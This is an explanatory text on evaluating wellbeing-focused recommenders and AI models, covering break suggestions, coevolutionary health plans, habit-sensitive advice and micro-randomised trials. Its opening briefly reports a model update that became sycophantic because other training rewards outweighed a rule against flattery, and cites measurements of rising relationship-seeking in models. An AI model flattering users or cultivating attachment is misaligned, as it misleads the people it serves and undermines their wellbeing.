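A rule can be published without acting as a threshold in practice. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but consistency with the Spec was one of several reward signals in training, so the others could outweigh it. The rule couldn't stop the update at launch either, because the launch process had no test for sycophancy. It began to work as a threshold only when OpenAI added a test that could block a launch.

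Outsiders can run such tests too. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. The test measures how the models write, and a high score doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. But a reviewer could repeat it at every release and ask for an explanation whenever the score exceeds an agreed maximum.

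### When to suggest a break

Many platforms offer break reminders, but users usually have to set them up. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed an algorithm that learns from each user's behaviour when to suggest a break. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Consumption is the predator and interest is the prey, so a user who consumes too much exhausts the interest that keeps them coming back.

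Let $v$ be how often the user visits, $z$ their interest (from 0 to 1) and $p$ the proportion of visits on which the system suggests a break instead of an item. Then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\alpha v + \beta z v(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z v(1-p).$$

The first equation makes visits fade at rate $\alpha$ unless good recommendations, with strength $\beta$, sustain them. In the second, interest recovers at a rate set by $\gamma$ and consumption depletes it at a rate set by $\delta$. Setting both changes to zero gives the long-run visit rate:

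$$v^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-p)}\right).$$

Take invented values of $\gamma/\delta = 10$ and $\beta/\alpha = 4$:

| Visits that get a break | Visits per day | Items shown per day | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 9.4 | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suggesting a break on half of all visits raises the visit rate by a third. In general, the best proportion of visits on which to suggest a break is $1 - 2\alpha/\beta$, and if $\beta$ is less than twice $\alpha$, the system should never suggest one.

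Saig and Rosenfeld define engagement as the number of interactions, and say that breaks sustain it by preserving wellbeing. But their equations include only interest in the content, not wellbeing. Nothing in them makes the system suggest a break because it is late, so if the late-night viewer is still interested at one in the morning, the best schedule for engagement may let them carry on until two. It also isn't clear that the user in the third row is better off opening the app ten times a day instead of 7.5.

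Whether breaks benefit the company also depends on what it counts. Breaks increase visits in the table, but in this model they always reduce the number of items shown. A subscription service might accept that, but a service that earns money from an advertisement beside every item would lose money.

The algorithm did much better than short-sighted alternatives in tests on behaviour simulated from two real datasets, but the tests did not include real users taking breaks. To use the method for wellbeing, a team could set a limit on unplanned late nights and let the algorithm find the most engaging schedule within that limit.

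### Breeding recommendations

Health apps often have to recommend several things that go together, such as meals and exercise, so the number of possible combinations is huge. EvoRecSys searches them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. In outline, such an algorithm works like this:

1. Create a population of random candidates, such as "porridge and a 20-minute walk" or "salad and a five-kilometre run".
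2. Score each one, for example on how well it suits the user's tastes and health goals.
3. Copy the better candidates, combine parts of them ("porridge and a five-kilometre run") and make occasional random changes.
4. Repeat for many generations.

In *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being recommender systems*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022) added a second population that competes with the first. Typically in such systems, one population contains solutions and the other contains tests, which get harder as the solutions improve. This helps when nobody can write a good scoring formula, but it fails if one side wins every contest. All the solutions then score zero, so the algorithm can't tell better ones from worse and both populations drift at random.

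Their remedy is to slow down the winning side and speed up the losing one. If the two populations win on average $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ of their contests, the gap is $d = |\sigma_A - \sigma_B|$. Whenever the gap grows, the algorithm replaces

$$\kappa = \left\lceil n\,d^{1/d} \right\rceil$$

of the $n$ members of each population. (The brackets mean rounding up.) In the weaker population, copies of the best members replace the worst. In the stronger one, copies of the worst replace the best. With 25 members on each side, a gap of 0.4 leads to three replacements and a gap of 0.8 to 19.

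Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge first tried this in a simple game in which strings of 100 binary digits compete to contain the most ones, with 100 trials at each setting. They then applied it to health recommendations and reported that the recommendations were better and more varied than those from EvoRecSys. This improvement doesn't show that anyone ate better or exercised more.

A varied population of plans is useful to a designer who satisfices because it offers several acceptable options instead of a single best one. Some requirements still have to be thresholds, such as leaving out peanuts for a user with a peanut allergy.

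### Staying near present habits

The plan with the highest health score may be one nobody would follow. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017), in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, give the example of an ideal low-fat diet that is too extreme for someone used to heartier food. They argue that a health recommender shouldn't move too far from the user's preferences, because it has to persuade the user.

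Suppose the benefit of a suggestion is its health gain multiplied by the chance that the user adopts it. With invented numbers for someone who eats fried food most evenings:

| Suggestion | Health gain if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven chips instead of fried ones | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Two home-cooked vegetable dinners a week | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| A strict low-fat diet | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

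The middle option is best. If the user adopts it and comes to like it, a stricter diet will be a smaller change next month than it would be today, and the app can suggest it then.

An app that counts only accepted suggestions would choose the oven chips and might keep suggesting equally small changes for years. It therefore also needs to measure what people eat. Gradual change is also wrong when the current habit is dangerous. A person who mixes sleeping tablets with alcohol needs a clear warning, even if advice to cut down slightly would be easier to follow.

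### Testing each prompt

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish with students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both the app group and the control group, as one would expect when students get to know each other, but it fell faster in the app group. Only the difference between the two groups can be credited to the app.

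Such a trial tests the whole app, so it can't show which messages helped or when to send them. A micro-randomised trial can, because each time the app could send a message, it sends or withholds it at random. The team then compares what the same people do after a message and after no message, and each person contributes hundreds of comparisons.

Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) used this method for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, they report on a six-week trial with 44 adults. The app could send a suggestion at five points in the day, which makes up to 210 randomisations per person. The researchers counted steps in the following half-hour:

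| Type of suggestion | Average effect on steps |
|---|---|
| Any suggestion | +14% (35 steps), just short of significance |
| A suggestion to walk | +24% (59 steps) |
| A suggestion to interrupt sitting | No detectable effect |

At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66%, but this effect declined steeply over the following weeks, which the averages don't show. A team that tested the app for only a few days would have greatly overestimated its effect.

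The results give a designer reason to drop the suggestions about sitting and send the others less often, but only a further trial could show whether rarer prompts stay effective for longer. Half an hour is also too short to show whether a user who walks at noon because of a prompt then skips a walk they would have taken at six, or whether too many prompts drive people away, as other notifications can. To detect these effects, the team has to assign different users to different numbers of prompts and follow them for months.
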